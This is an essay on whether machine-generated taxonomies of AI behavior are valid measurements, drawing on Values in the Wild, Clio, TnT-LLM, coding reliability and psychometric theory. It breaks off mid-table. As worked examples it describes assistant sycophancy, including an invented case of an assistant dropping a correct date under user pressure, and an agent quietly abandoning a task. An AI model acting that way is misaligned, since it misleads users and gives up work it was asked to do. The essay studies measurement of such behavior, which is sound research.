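# Construct validity of machine-generated taxonomies in studies of model behavior

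## What a machine-generated taxonomy is and how one is made

A machine-generated taxonomy is a set of categories, usually arranged in levels, that a language model produces from a large collection of texts. Researchers who study AI systems build these taxonomies because there are too many records for people to read. A popular chatbot produces millions of conversations, and a single run of a software agent can take hundreds of steps. A model reads the records, labels what it finds, and groups the labels into categories. Researchers then publish the categories as findings about how an AI system behaves.

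One such finding comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude expressed 3,307 different values over about a week of ordinary conversations, and that these values form five top-level groups. Practical values, which concern quality, efficiency and getting things done, made up 31.4% of all the value expressions they counted. Epistemic values, which concern knowledge and sound reasoning, made up 22.2%, followed by social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). The most common single value was "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations they analyzed.

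How much of this is a fact about Claude is a question of construct validity. A construct is the property a study claims to measure, here the values an assistant expresses. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading the numbers as a measurement of that property. Judging it requires knowing how the numbers were produced. In this case, a language model, a clustering algorithm and many human decisions all contributed to them.

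The target model is the AI system under study. The annotator model is the language model that reads the material and writes, groups or assigns labels. A transcript is the record of one conversation or one agent run. In *Values in the Wild*, the target and annotator models were both versions of Claude.

### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

The method builds on Clio, a system Anthropic developed so its staff could see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. To protect privacy, the annotator model leaves out names and other identifying details, and the system withholds very small groups from the analyst. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of analyzing 100,000 conversations at about $49, which helps explain the method's appeal.

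Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, dated February 18 to 25, 2025. A small Claude model rated each one on a four-point scale from purely objective to purely subjective, and they kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) with the two most subjective ratings. They reasoned that an assistant has little occasion to show values when asked for the capital of France. That is sensible, but the cutoff also excluded a good deal of routine programming help, since their instructions list "Debug this function" as an example of the second point on the scale and "How should I architect this application?" as an example of the third. Including the second point would presumably have changed the mix of values.

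Researchers choose what unit to sample before they apply any filter. Tamkin and colleagues describe randomly sampling conversations in some analyses and Claude's individual replies in others. Sampling replies gives more weight to long conversations, because they contain more replies.

Next the annotator model read each remaining transcript and answered a question about it. In the values study, it had to identify the values that the assistant's messages "actively express or demonstrate", looking for places where the assistant supports the user's values, brings in considerations of its own, or redirects a request. It answered with a list of labels, each one to four words long, or with "none". Huang and colleagues give examples from public conversations in the WildChat dataset. When a user wanted a shorter title for an artificial dessert sold as a shop-window prop, the annotator model returned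 "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". When a user pressed the assistant to declare foreign-exchange trading forbidden under Islamic law, it returned "epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise".

The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, which is broad enough to include ordinary good service. They discussed leaving out the helpfulness and professionalism expected of any assistant, but kept them because these traits make up a large part of what the system expresses. The decision is defensible, but without it the most frequent value in the headline table would have been left out.

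After the privacy steps discarded any label that only one or a few conversations had produced, 3,307 different labels remained. Even so, three quarters of them each occur less than 0.04% of the time.

Researchers can use Clio to ask any question about a transcript. To study how people use Claude, Tamkin and colleagues asked the annotator model what task the user wanted done. Its answers were at most two sentences long and contained no proper nouns. They point out that the wording of the question controls what the answers contain and so influences which conversations end up close together. Two conversations about tax law may be close together when the question is about the topic, but far apart when it is about the user's prompting style.

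### Grouping the answers

To group thousands of short texts, the pipeline first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A separate, smaller model produces the embeddings, and it has been trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The model used in Clio and *Values in the Wild* gives 768 numbers per text. These numbers can be treated as coordinates in a 768-dimensional space, where texts with more similar meanings are closer together. "Honesty" should be near "truthfulness" and far from "playfulness". When researchers choose an embedding model, they also choose a notion of similarity that nobody on the project wrote down.

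The next step is k-means, a clustering algorithm. The researcher picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k center points in the space. It assigns each item to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its items, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of the squared distances between the items and their centers. The algorithm always returns k groups. If the points are spread evenly over a square and k is ten, it divides the square into ten patches, and nothing in the output shows that there were no gaps between the patches.

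Tamkin and colleagues describe their data as "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", without clean separations, and report that k-means works surprisingly well for marking out neighborhoods in it. The boundaries of a Clio cluster could therefore have been drawn somewhat differently, though the cluster can still be a perfectly good unit for counting. They adjust the number of clusters, k, to the size of the dataset and do not publish the values they used, since an abuser could use them to work out how large a coordinated campaign could grow before Clio gave it its own cluster. That is a good reason to withhold the values, but it means that outsiders cannot rerun the analysis with the same setting.

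K-means also assigns every item to a cluster, whereas some other methods can leave items out. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, shortened each embedding from 768 numbers to 20 and used one of these other methods. It left out 32,835 prompts (52.4%) as noise that belonged to no tight group, though the exact share depends on the settings. K-means would have spread those prompts among the topics, and a reader of the resulting table could not have told which topics had a dense core and which included many prompts that fit poorly.

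Once the groups exist, a model names them. In Clio, the model is given 50 summaries drawn at random from a group and the 50 closest summaries outside it, and writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The researchers also set the form of the name, which for user requests must be an instruction, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party".

The pipeline then repeats the process upward to build a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters and uses k-means to sort them into neighborhoods of about 40, because the whole list may be too long for the model to read at once. The annotator model proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges near-duplicates across neighborhoods, assigns every lower cluster to a parent, and renames each parent to fit its final contents. So above the bottom level, k-means only determines which clusters the model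 sees together, and the model draws the boundaries. The prompts also affect the taxonomy in ways a reader of the finished version would not guess. The model must choose a single parent even where several would fit, and Tamkin and colleagues told it that names which clearly describe harmful behavior are "slightly preferred". That preference is reasonable for a safety team, but it would bias the taxonomy in a study meant to describe ordinary use.

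Higher levels of the hierarchy lose some of the distinctions made at lower levels. Tamkin and colleagues trace several WildChat conversations through the hierarchy. In one, a user asks which concepts are real epistemologically but not metaphysically, and in another, a user asks for help with memory use on a graphics processor. The two conversations are in sensible, separate clusters at the bottom level, but at the top both fall under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

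Huang and colleagues ran this hierarchy procedure on the value labels themselves, so their taxonomy groups values by how close their labels are in meaning. Two values can share a branch even if they never occur in the same conversation.

They also decided in advance that the tree would have four levels, with five groups at the top. A formula sets target sizes for the middle levels so that each level is smaller than the one below by the same factor. For 3,307 values, five top groups and three steps up, that factor is the cube root of 5/3,307, or about 0.115, which gives targets of roughly 380 and 44 groups for the two middle levels. Clio's prompts let the model return anything from half to one and a half times its target. The published taxonomy has 266 and 26 groups at these levels, both within that range. Finally, the researchers reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote the names and descriptions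 they found unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

The headline number of value groups, five, was an input rather than a finding from the conversations. The material and the annotator model could determine which five groups there were and how much fell into each.

### Having a model write the list directly

The other main family of methods has a language model write the categories itself, without using embeddings. The standard example is TnT-LLM, which Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) built at Microsoft to analyze conversations with the Bing chatbot. A model first summarizes each conversation for a stated purpose, such as detecting the user's intent. The summaries go into batches of 200. The model writes an initial list of categories, with names and descriptions, from the first batch. For each later batch, it checks how well the current list fits the new summaries, notes the problems and revises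 the list. The model then reviews the result in response to a final prompt. A separate step assigns conversations to the finished categories, with an "Other" option for those that fit nowhere.

Researchers make no fewer choices here, but they make them at different points. Wan and colleagues wrote the statement of purpose, set the length of the summaries and the size of the batches, and told the model to produce 10 categories of intent and 25 of subject matter. They ran the procedure ten times and kept the list that did best on held-out data.

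Wan and colleagues also compared it with the clustering approach, using k-means to form the same numbers of groups, 10 and 25, and having a model name them. Three of the researchers rated the results on 200 English conversations without knowing which method had produced which label. Some of the clustering versions did well on subject matter, but the clustering approach failed to capture users' intent. The researchers suggest that an embedding easily picks up the subject of a conversation because it is apparent in the text, while intent takes some reasoning to work out. This is a concern for studies of behavior. An assistant that quietly gives up on a task does so in different words in a spreadsheet and in a short story, so a method that groups by wording and topic may well put the two cases in different groups.

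A later comparison supports this. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared TnT-LLM with CLIMB, a method that clusters first and names the clusters afterward, on material for which software engineering researchers had already built eight taxonomies by hand. Language models scored every taxonomy from 1 to 5 on up to twelve criteria, after their ratings had been found to roughly match those of two human judges. On average, TnT-LLM scored about the same as the human taxonomies. CLIMB scored almost a full point lower, and its categories overlapped more. The gap nearly closed on a dataset whose categories matched words in the text, and it was wider where the categories had to be inferred, such as the cause of a failure from a build log. But CLIMB was 15 to 40 times faster and 8 to 49 times cheaper. It also kept to the specified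 size, while on the deepest of the eight taxonomies TnT-LLM produced more than three times as many categories as the experts had, even though the researchers had specified the number.

Newer tools combine methods from different families. *Taxi* (2026) describes a system for agent runs that can create one branch of a tree with k-means, another with a text pattern and a third with a plain-English definition. A category in such a tree may therefore be based on closeness in the embedding space, specific wording or a written definition, and each needs different checks.

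Researchers also shape the taxonomy when they leave the number of categories open. *AgentHabit* (2026) prompts a model to compare different agents' runs on one task and list the dimensions on which they differ, without setting how many. But the prompt rules out any dimension that would put nearly all the runs in one group, so a habit that every agent shares cannot appear in the result.

### Codes, codebooks and agreement

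Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from the social sciences, where researchers have sorted interviews and field notes by hand for decades. A code is a short label for something seen in a text. In open coding, the analyst writes codes while reading, with no list fixed in advance. Open coding is part of grounded theory, a method from the 1960s in which categories are supposed to come from the material rather than a prior hypothesis.

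Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automated the full procedure. One model reads an agent's run and writes codes of two to five words, each tied to a step and a short quotation. A second model groups the codes from a batch of runs into categories. A third compares these with the existing categories and adds, merges, splits or flags categories. The process stops at what grounded theorists call saturation, defined here as two rounds in a row that add fewer new categories than a set threshold. This gives a reason for stopping, which most pipelines lack, but when the process stops still depends partly on the researchers' choices. Lu and colleagues told the third model to merge categories wherever it could, and that instruction alone slows the growth of the list.

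In open coding, a model labels text without a preset list of categories, and it produces many different labels. In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026), a model used 833 different labels for 2,874 student messages. That is too many categories to report, so the labels then have to be grouped.

The grouping may end in a codebook, which is a final list of codes with definitions and rules for applying them. *RSI-Forge* (2026), which examines AI agents working on research problems, used both open coding and a fixed codebook. In one analysis, the annotator model coded the sessions openly and produced 62 families of practices. In another, it proposed ten categories from a sample of 24 documents, and the researchers froze that codebook before counting anything. All the labels came from a model, and no human validated them. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive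 Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) involved people more. A model coded teachers' conversations with an AI system openly, two researchers reviewed a sample of 1,000 outputs, and the resulting closed list of labels was then applied to a fresh set of 11,539 exchanges.

An advantage of a frozen codebook is that a second coder can apply it. *Values in the Wild* had no such list when it generated its labels. The annotator model wrote new labels for each conversation, so "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" all count as separate values. The number of values counted in Claude therefore depends partly on how consistently the annotator model's labels are worded.

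Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent coding gives the same result. The obvious measure is the share of transcripts on which two coders agree, but this overstates reliability when a category is rare. If two coders read the same 100 transcripts and each flag 10 for flattery, they agree on 80 even when they flag none of the same ones.

| | Coder B flags | Coder B does not | Total |
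|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 transcripts out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged 10% at random would both flag a given transcript 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass over it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

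kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score is modest because, as the table shows, the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 transcripts that at least one of them flagged. If each coder had flagged half of the transcripts and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

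This matters a great deal for long lists of rare categories. If a value occurs in 0.04% of conversations, two coders assigning it at random at that rate would agree more than 99.9% of the time. Kappa, by contrast, can seem too low when nearly all items fall on one side, so Nakashima and colleagues used a different coefficient for some of their comparisons. For more than two coders, researchers usually use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which apply the same kind of correction.

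Agreement scores are often middling in practice. When Wan and colleagues had people assign each of 400 conversations to its main category, Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the 25 subject categories and 0.55 for the 10 intents, so the shorter list was harder to apply. When coders could mark every label that fitted, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the human consensus fell to 0.27 for intents and 0.10 for subjects, mainly because GPT-4 marked far more labels than people did. Huang and colleagues had reviewers check samples of the annotator model's output, and most of it passed. They did not test agreement between the reviewers, which they list as a limitation.

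Good agreement between coders would not establish that a label is valid. In a case Huang and colleagues describe, a user asks for a prayer, Claude writes one, and the annotator model may record "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values. Two coders with the same instructions could choose that label every time and reach a kappa of 1, but the label might still describe only what the user asked for and nothing about the assistant. Accounts of validity differ over what would settle such a case, but more agreement would not settle it. Agreement is even less informative about validity when both coders are copies of one language model, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

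### Three rival explanations for a category

A category may appear in a finished taxonomy because the target model behaves that way, but the pipeline allows three other explanations. Researchers have to rule these out before they can safely draw that conclusion about the model.

The prompt may have produced the category. Huang and colleagues ran a second version of their question that counted only values the assistant states outright. For the conversation about the dessert title, the original question had yielded four values, and the narrower one yielded "none". Across the whole study, they found no AI values in 1.4% of conversations and no human values in 54.9%. They attributed this gap to having accepted implied values from Claude but only explicit ones from users.

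A category may also come from the annotator model's habits, such as which concepts and words it tends to use and which details it tends to mention. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behavior because its training emphasizes helpfulness. They add that Claude may also be better placed than an outsider to recognize the principles behind its own replies. Both could be true, and we cannot separate the two effects using the published percentages.

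The remaining possibility is granularity, the number of categories and levels. Changing it may split a category in two, merge it with a neighboring one or prevent it from forming.

All three may affect the same category. The largest group in *Values in the Wild* is practical values, at 31.4%. The question defined values broadly enough to include everyday good service, the model answering it came from a family trained to be helpful, and the tree allowed exactly five top-level groups. Claude may well be as practical as the figure suggests, but a somewhat less practical assistant could have produced the same figure if the model reading its responses tended to pick out practical values.

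## Stating what the categories are supposed to represent

That 31.4% figure is good enough for a designer who wants a rough picture of Claude's replies, but too uncertain for a company to rely on when choosing between two assistants.

Researchers can use one category to make several different claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. Suppose an annotator model reads 10,000 transcripts and one of the categories it produces is "sycophancy", the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true. The researchers might say that the category is a good place to look for problems, that 5% of the conversations contain sycophancy, or that one target model is more sycophantic than another. They might also say that sycophancy is a real and distinct kind of behavior rather than a convenient label for several different things.

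### Four claims about one category

The most modest claim is that a taxonomy is a useful map of a dataset. Anthropic's safety staff used Clio this way. They found a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts wanted search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. Other clusters revealed that an automated safety filter was flagging harmless conversations about combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. In both cases people checked what the clusters pointed to, which is the evidence this claim needs. Tamkin and colleagues call Clio's outputs a starting point that needs further validation before anyone bases decisions on them. They also warn that several clusters may describe the same behavior. This does little harm in a map but would inflate a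 count of behaviors. Clio also cannot prove that a behavior is absent, and it will miss a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

Claims about frequency require more accurate labels than searches for examples do. For instance, the claim that "helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of Claude's conversations is right only if the annotator model's misses and false alarms are few or happen to cancel out. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 transcripts are sycophantic. The annotator model catches 180 of them but also flags 3% of the other 9,800, which adds 294 false alarms. With 474 transcripts flagged, the researchers report a rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%. The category is still very good for finding sycophancy, because someone can read the 474 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000 and find 90% of the sycophantic ones.

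To compare models, researchers need the annotator model to make errors at similar rates on each one. Suppose a second target model has a true rate of 4%. If the annotator model's error rates stay the same as before, it flags 648 transcripts, and the researchers rank the two models correctly but understate the gap. But suppose the second model writes in a cooler tone, and the annotator model tends to label warmth as flattery. It might then wrongly flag only 1% of the second model's non-sycophantic transcripts. The total would fall to 456, and the second model would look slightly less sycophantic than the first even though it is twice as sycophantic.

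Something similar has happened with real data. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen codes developed by sociologists. On ten of the codes, the models' errors varied with who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the differences were large enough to reverse a relationship in the data. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on the human codes showed such errors on only one code, so the task itself did not cause the problem.

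A category must also mean the same thing in each system. MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail, came from systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) applies the list to agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Some of the failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same form in these systems. Others change their meaning, because an act can be loyal to one person and a failure toward another. Withholding information is probably one of these, so a table comparing how often the two sorts of system "withhold information" could count different things under the same name, even if every figure were accurate.

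The strongest claim is that behavior really divides into these kinds. For example, researchers might claim that there are 14 ways for agent teams to fail, not just that the failures can be sorted under 14 headings. Evidence for such a claim would include different methods and materials producing the same boundaries, few cases falling between categories, and categories that predict facts not used to form them. No clustering algorithm alone can show that the claim is true, partly for mathematical reasons.

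For agent failures, the first of these conditions looks doubtful. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 types, drawn from published research and from problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It finds no counterpart in MAST for the types that cover 63% of the GitHub episodes. The researchers also inspected 50 episodes individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, although these judgments agreed with the mapping for only 36 of the 50. Part of the mismatch comes from scope, since the GitHub material covers building and maintaining these systems as well as running them. But the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) shows that researchers also divide the same failures by where in the system they occur, by the stage of the work, or by their causes, and it is hard to see why any one of these should be the true division.

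The four claims cannot be ordered so that each one depends on the one before it. Frequencies can be correct even for arbitrary categories, as long as the rules for assigning cases to them are clear. A census can accurately count people aged 25 to 34, for example, even though people don't become a different kind of person at 35. In the sycophancy example, the ranking of the two models was still correct when a frequency was more than double its true value.

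People who build taxonomies often don't claim that their categories are real divisions in the data. Tamkin and colleagues, as noted earlier, think of conversations as a continuous manifold. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that writes a failure taxonomy for each new agent system. The paper says that it uses the word "induce" because there is no hidden true taxonomy to infer. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) treats clusters of model conversations as a discrete description of a continuous space, and notes that two conversations can fall in different clusters while remaining close in meaning. Other studies could borrow the wording of *FoodReact-AR* (2026), a study of how readers react to Arabic posts about food insecurity. Its clusters overlap, so it presents them as ideal types, meaning simplified profiles that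 real cases resemble to varying degrees.

Disclaimers about what the categories represent tend to stay in the methods section. A headline that a model "has five types of values" makes the strongest claim about those categories, even if the researchers didn't intend it.

### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists have argued about how to define validity since the 1950s, because they too measure things nobody can observe directly. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, notes that no definition satisfies all sides.

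Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that a construct's meaning depends on its place in a nomological network, a set of laws connecting the construct to other constructs and to observable things. Researchers test the construct by testing the network's predictions.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. To decide between the two, they imagine further results. Scores also correlate with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is (0.45), with how badly he thinks after painful electric shocks (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class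 or career goals, though a test of ambition should. These results support the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one. Even then, they wrote, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'"

A researcher could treat sycophancy in the same way. If the category means what its name suggests, an assistant should receive the code more often when users state an opinion before asking for one, and less often when they say a stranger wrote an essay than when they present the same essay as their own. How often the code appears should depend little on the length of the replies. If it varies with length but not with the users' opinions, the category is measuring something other than sycophancy.

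Cronbach and Meehl also saw the danger in naming a cluster. They imagine a psychologist who gives people seven short tests and finds that four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, go together. The psychologist decides that the common element is the "manipulation of words". Then a puzzle with colored blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to belong to the same group, and the name no longer fits. Unlike a list of the group's members, a name is a guess that they share some property and that new cases with that property will behave like the old ones. This is also true of the names an annotator model gives to clusters.

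Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use such networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score and the actions they base on it, including the social consequences, and is "not a property of the test." He used "score" for any coding or summary of consistent behavior, including qualitative ones, so the term covers a machine-generated taxonomy. On his view, a sycophancy category might be valid for choosing which transcripts a safety team should read but invalid for ranking products.

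Messick named two threats to validity that are common in taxonomies. Construct underrepresentation means the measure is too narrow, as when a sycophancy code covers flattery but misses cases where an assistant abandons a correct answer under pressure. Construct-irrelevant variance means the measure also picks up things outside the construct, such as ordinary courtesy. He admitted that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power" if that term is defined to include communication.

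Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) found all this too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, they argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. They thought researchers should study how the attribute produces the score instead of cataloguing correlations with other attributes. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the same three psychologists argue that a model of differences between individuals does not describe what goes on within any one of them. By the same logic, a sycophancy scale might put fifty language models in a sensible order even if none of them contains a sycophancy mechanism.

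Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three accounts for research on language models and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an attribute such as reasoning, and that researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular place. He finds Messick's approach too broad because it covers so many considerations that the construct itself gets little attention. Borsboom had objected that few psychological terms have a unique place in any network. Freiesleben replies that networks in psychology are thin because psychologists can rarely test the same people on many things, whereas it is easy to give a language model another test.

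Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the main "capability" behind them appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so almost any two scores will correlate. A network of these correlations can therefore look well supported but provide little information about the construct.

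Borsboom's account is also easier to satisfy for taxonomies of behavior than for taxonomies of capabilities. Whether an assistant withdrew a correct answer is a fact about the transcript, and a good annotator model should assign the code because the withdrawal happened. A frequency claim requires nothing more. The account becomes hard to satisfy when researchers move from "the assistant did this in 2% of conversations" to "the assistant has a sycophantic disposition", and harder still when they say that the disposition is a natural kind.

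Under any of these accounts, researchers have to say what they are measuring, but many do not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. Still, people who build a benchmark at least choose what to measure before they start, whereas in open coding a category is named first and someone has to define it afterward.

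### Usefulness, interpretation and agreement

Political scientists who analyze large collections of text have taken a more practical view. In *Text as Data* (2013), Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart argued that all quantitative models of language are wrong because none describes how people produce text. They concluded that researchers should judge a model by how well it helps with a particular task, and should not expect one method to be best for every task. They also wanted researchers to validate each application, using human coding when the categories are fixed beforehand and several kinds of evidence when an algorithm has found them. This view fits the map claim well. It also allows frequency claims if the validation is good enough, but it doesn't support the idea that the categories are kinds in nature.

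Qualitative researchers disagree about where categories come from. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, who set out grounded theory in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), held that categories emerge from the data as an analyst repeatedly compares incidents. They said the resulting theory should fit the situation and explain what is going on in it. Kathy Charmaz, who had studied with them, argued in *Constructing Grounded Theory* that researchers construct categories through their dealings with people and material rather than discover them, and that they should examine their own part in the result.

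Researchers shape a machine-generated taxonomy when they write the prompt, choose which conversations to keep and decide how readily the model should merge categories. Charmaz's view that researchers construct categories therefore describes the work better than the language of discovery that reports often use, in which categories "emerge" from the "bottom up".

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, go further. Their method interprets patterns of meaning in interviews and other texts. In their view, analysts make themes rather than find them in the data, and an analyst's own perspective is a resource for the work. Two analysts can make different themes from the same interviews and both do good work, so Braun and Clarke reject agreement between coders as a test of quality. High agreement, they argue, may show only that the coders have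 learned to code alike. In 2025 they joined Tanisha Jowsey, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine in rejecting generative AI for reflexive qualitative research altogether. They argued that such systems cannot make meaning, that this research should remain a human practice, and that the technology's social and environmental harms also count against it.

Braun and Clarke never accepted agreement as the test of interpretive coding, so Pita's report that some language models now agree very well with people on such coding does not answer their objection. They also regard coding itself as interpretation, so they would still object if researchers used the model only to assign codes and did the interpretation themselves.

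Someone who reports that 5% of conversations contain sycophancy is claiming that other people would find about the same rate if they applied the same codebook to the same transcripts. If a second coder finds 12%, at least one of them has made a mistake or the codebook is unclear, and appealing to the richness of interpretation doesn't resolve the disagreement. Braun and Clarke distinguish their method from approaches that rely on a fixed codebook and reliable coding. Their criticism does apply to researchers who mix the two by citing thematic analysis as their method, describing the themes as discoveries, and then offering a kappa score as proof that the themes are good.

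### Right codes for the wrong reasons

Pita, of Lusófona University in Lisbon, distrusts agreement for almost the opposite reason. An annotator model may agree with people only because it responds to a correlate, a feature of the text that usually accompanies the construct. He cites an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models had learned to classify the second sentence as following from the first when the two shared most of their words. On pairs chosen so that this shortcut would fail, their accuracy fell below 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

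Human raters can be misled by the same cues as a model. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judge how attracted the daters were. The model's judgments correlated more strongly with the raters' judgments (0.21 to 0.35) than either did with whether the couple exchanged contact details (about 0.12). Both treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

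Pita's remedy, which he calls grain calibration, shows how each text gets its code. Researchers divide the construct into the components that its theory requires. To count as "care", one of the values in a psychological theory of morality, a text must refer to suffering or vulnerability, a sentient being's welfare must be at stake, and the writer must take a stance toward the suffering. A surgeon's report of an injury meets the first condition but not the last. Each component becomes one or more yes-or-no questions, and the annotator model must quote the words that justify each answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a code. When the code is wrong, a researcher can see which answer caused the error.

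In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, Pita (2026) tried this on "authority", another value from the same theory, using 748 Reddit comments translated into European Portuguese. A comment gets the code if it mentions an authority or the social order and also either takes a stance on obedience or judges a power-holder's conduct or fitness. Taking a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values also qualifies a comment on its own. He scored each annotator model against human coders twice, once after giving it the whole codebook in a single prompt and once after asking it the questions separately and applying the rule to its answers. The scores are F1 values, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both misses and false alarms.

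| Annotator model | Language of instructions | Single prompt | Separate questions and rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, 9 billion parameters | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, 9 billion parameters | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

By the usual standard, AMALIA, Portugal's national language model, comes within six points of much larger models when given instructions in Portuguese. But the theory's rule reproduces only about half of that performance, and Pita concludes that the rest probably comes from shortcuts. GPT-OSS shows almost no gap on the same comments, so the translation is unlikely to be the cause.

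Another possible explanation is that a small model may be bad at answering the separate questions. AMALIA found an authority or the social order in only 17.9% of the 448 comments that Pita had reserved for the main test, although about half of the full set had the authority code. That failure alone would produce a large gap, however the model handled the single prompt. Pita does have some direct evidence of shortcuts. Of 46 comments that AMALIA coded as authority and no human coder did, a panel traced 36 to surface features such as general moral outrage or the mere presence of a powerful person. However, the panel consisted of copies of Claude, and its two readers agreed on only 63% of the cases before a third reading settled the rest. Pita grants that a gap near zero is not conclusive either, because it shows only that the model can reach the codes through the theory, not that it does so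 when given a single prompt.

A critic might say that the method only moves the judgment from the model to the researcher who divides up the construct. Pita answers that a poor division can be detected: the gap widens, a question that is essential to the theory has no influence on the code, or answers to questions that should be independent are correlated. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the first two checks use human codes as the standard, and in the speed-dating study both the humans and the model had mistaken the same correlate for the construct. Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a new measure can improve on the standard it was first checked against, as the thermometer improved on the human sense of hot and cold. To show that this has happened, researchers need evidence from outside the coding.

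### Applying the method to sycophancy

Pita restricts the method to constructs with a prior theory and excludes categories that researchers have built from the data, as in grounded theory. That rules out most machine-generated categories as they first emerge. If "sycophancy" came from open coding, researchers must first write a definition that could turn out to be wrong, then use it to code new transcripts. The results will support the new codebook but not the counts from the original clusters.

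A workable definition might be that the assistant moves its stated judgment toward what the user appears to want, against the evidence and without a good reason. This yields five questions. Has the user shown which answer they would like? Does the assistant's judgment move that way? Does the transcript contain grounds against that judgment, such as the assistant's own earlier answer? Has the user supplied new evidence for it? Did the user openly ask for a one-sided reply? The rule assigns the code when the answers to the first three are yes and the answers to the last two are no. Every yes needs a quotation. Here is how the rule treats four invented transcripts:

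| Transcript | Wish shown | Moves toward it | Grounds against | New evidence | One-sided by request | Sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant dates the start of the First World War to 1914. The user insists on 1915, and the assistant apologizes and agrees. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The assistant says that a function can handle an empty list. The user doubts it and pastes an error message, and the assistant apologizes and agrees. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
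| The assistant lists a policy's drawbacks, then writes the one-sided debate speech in its favor that the user has requested. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
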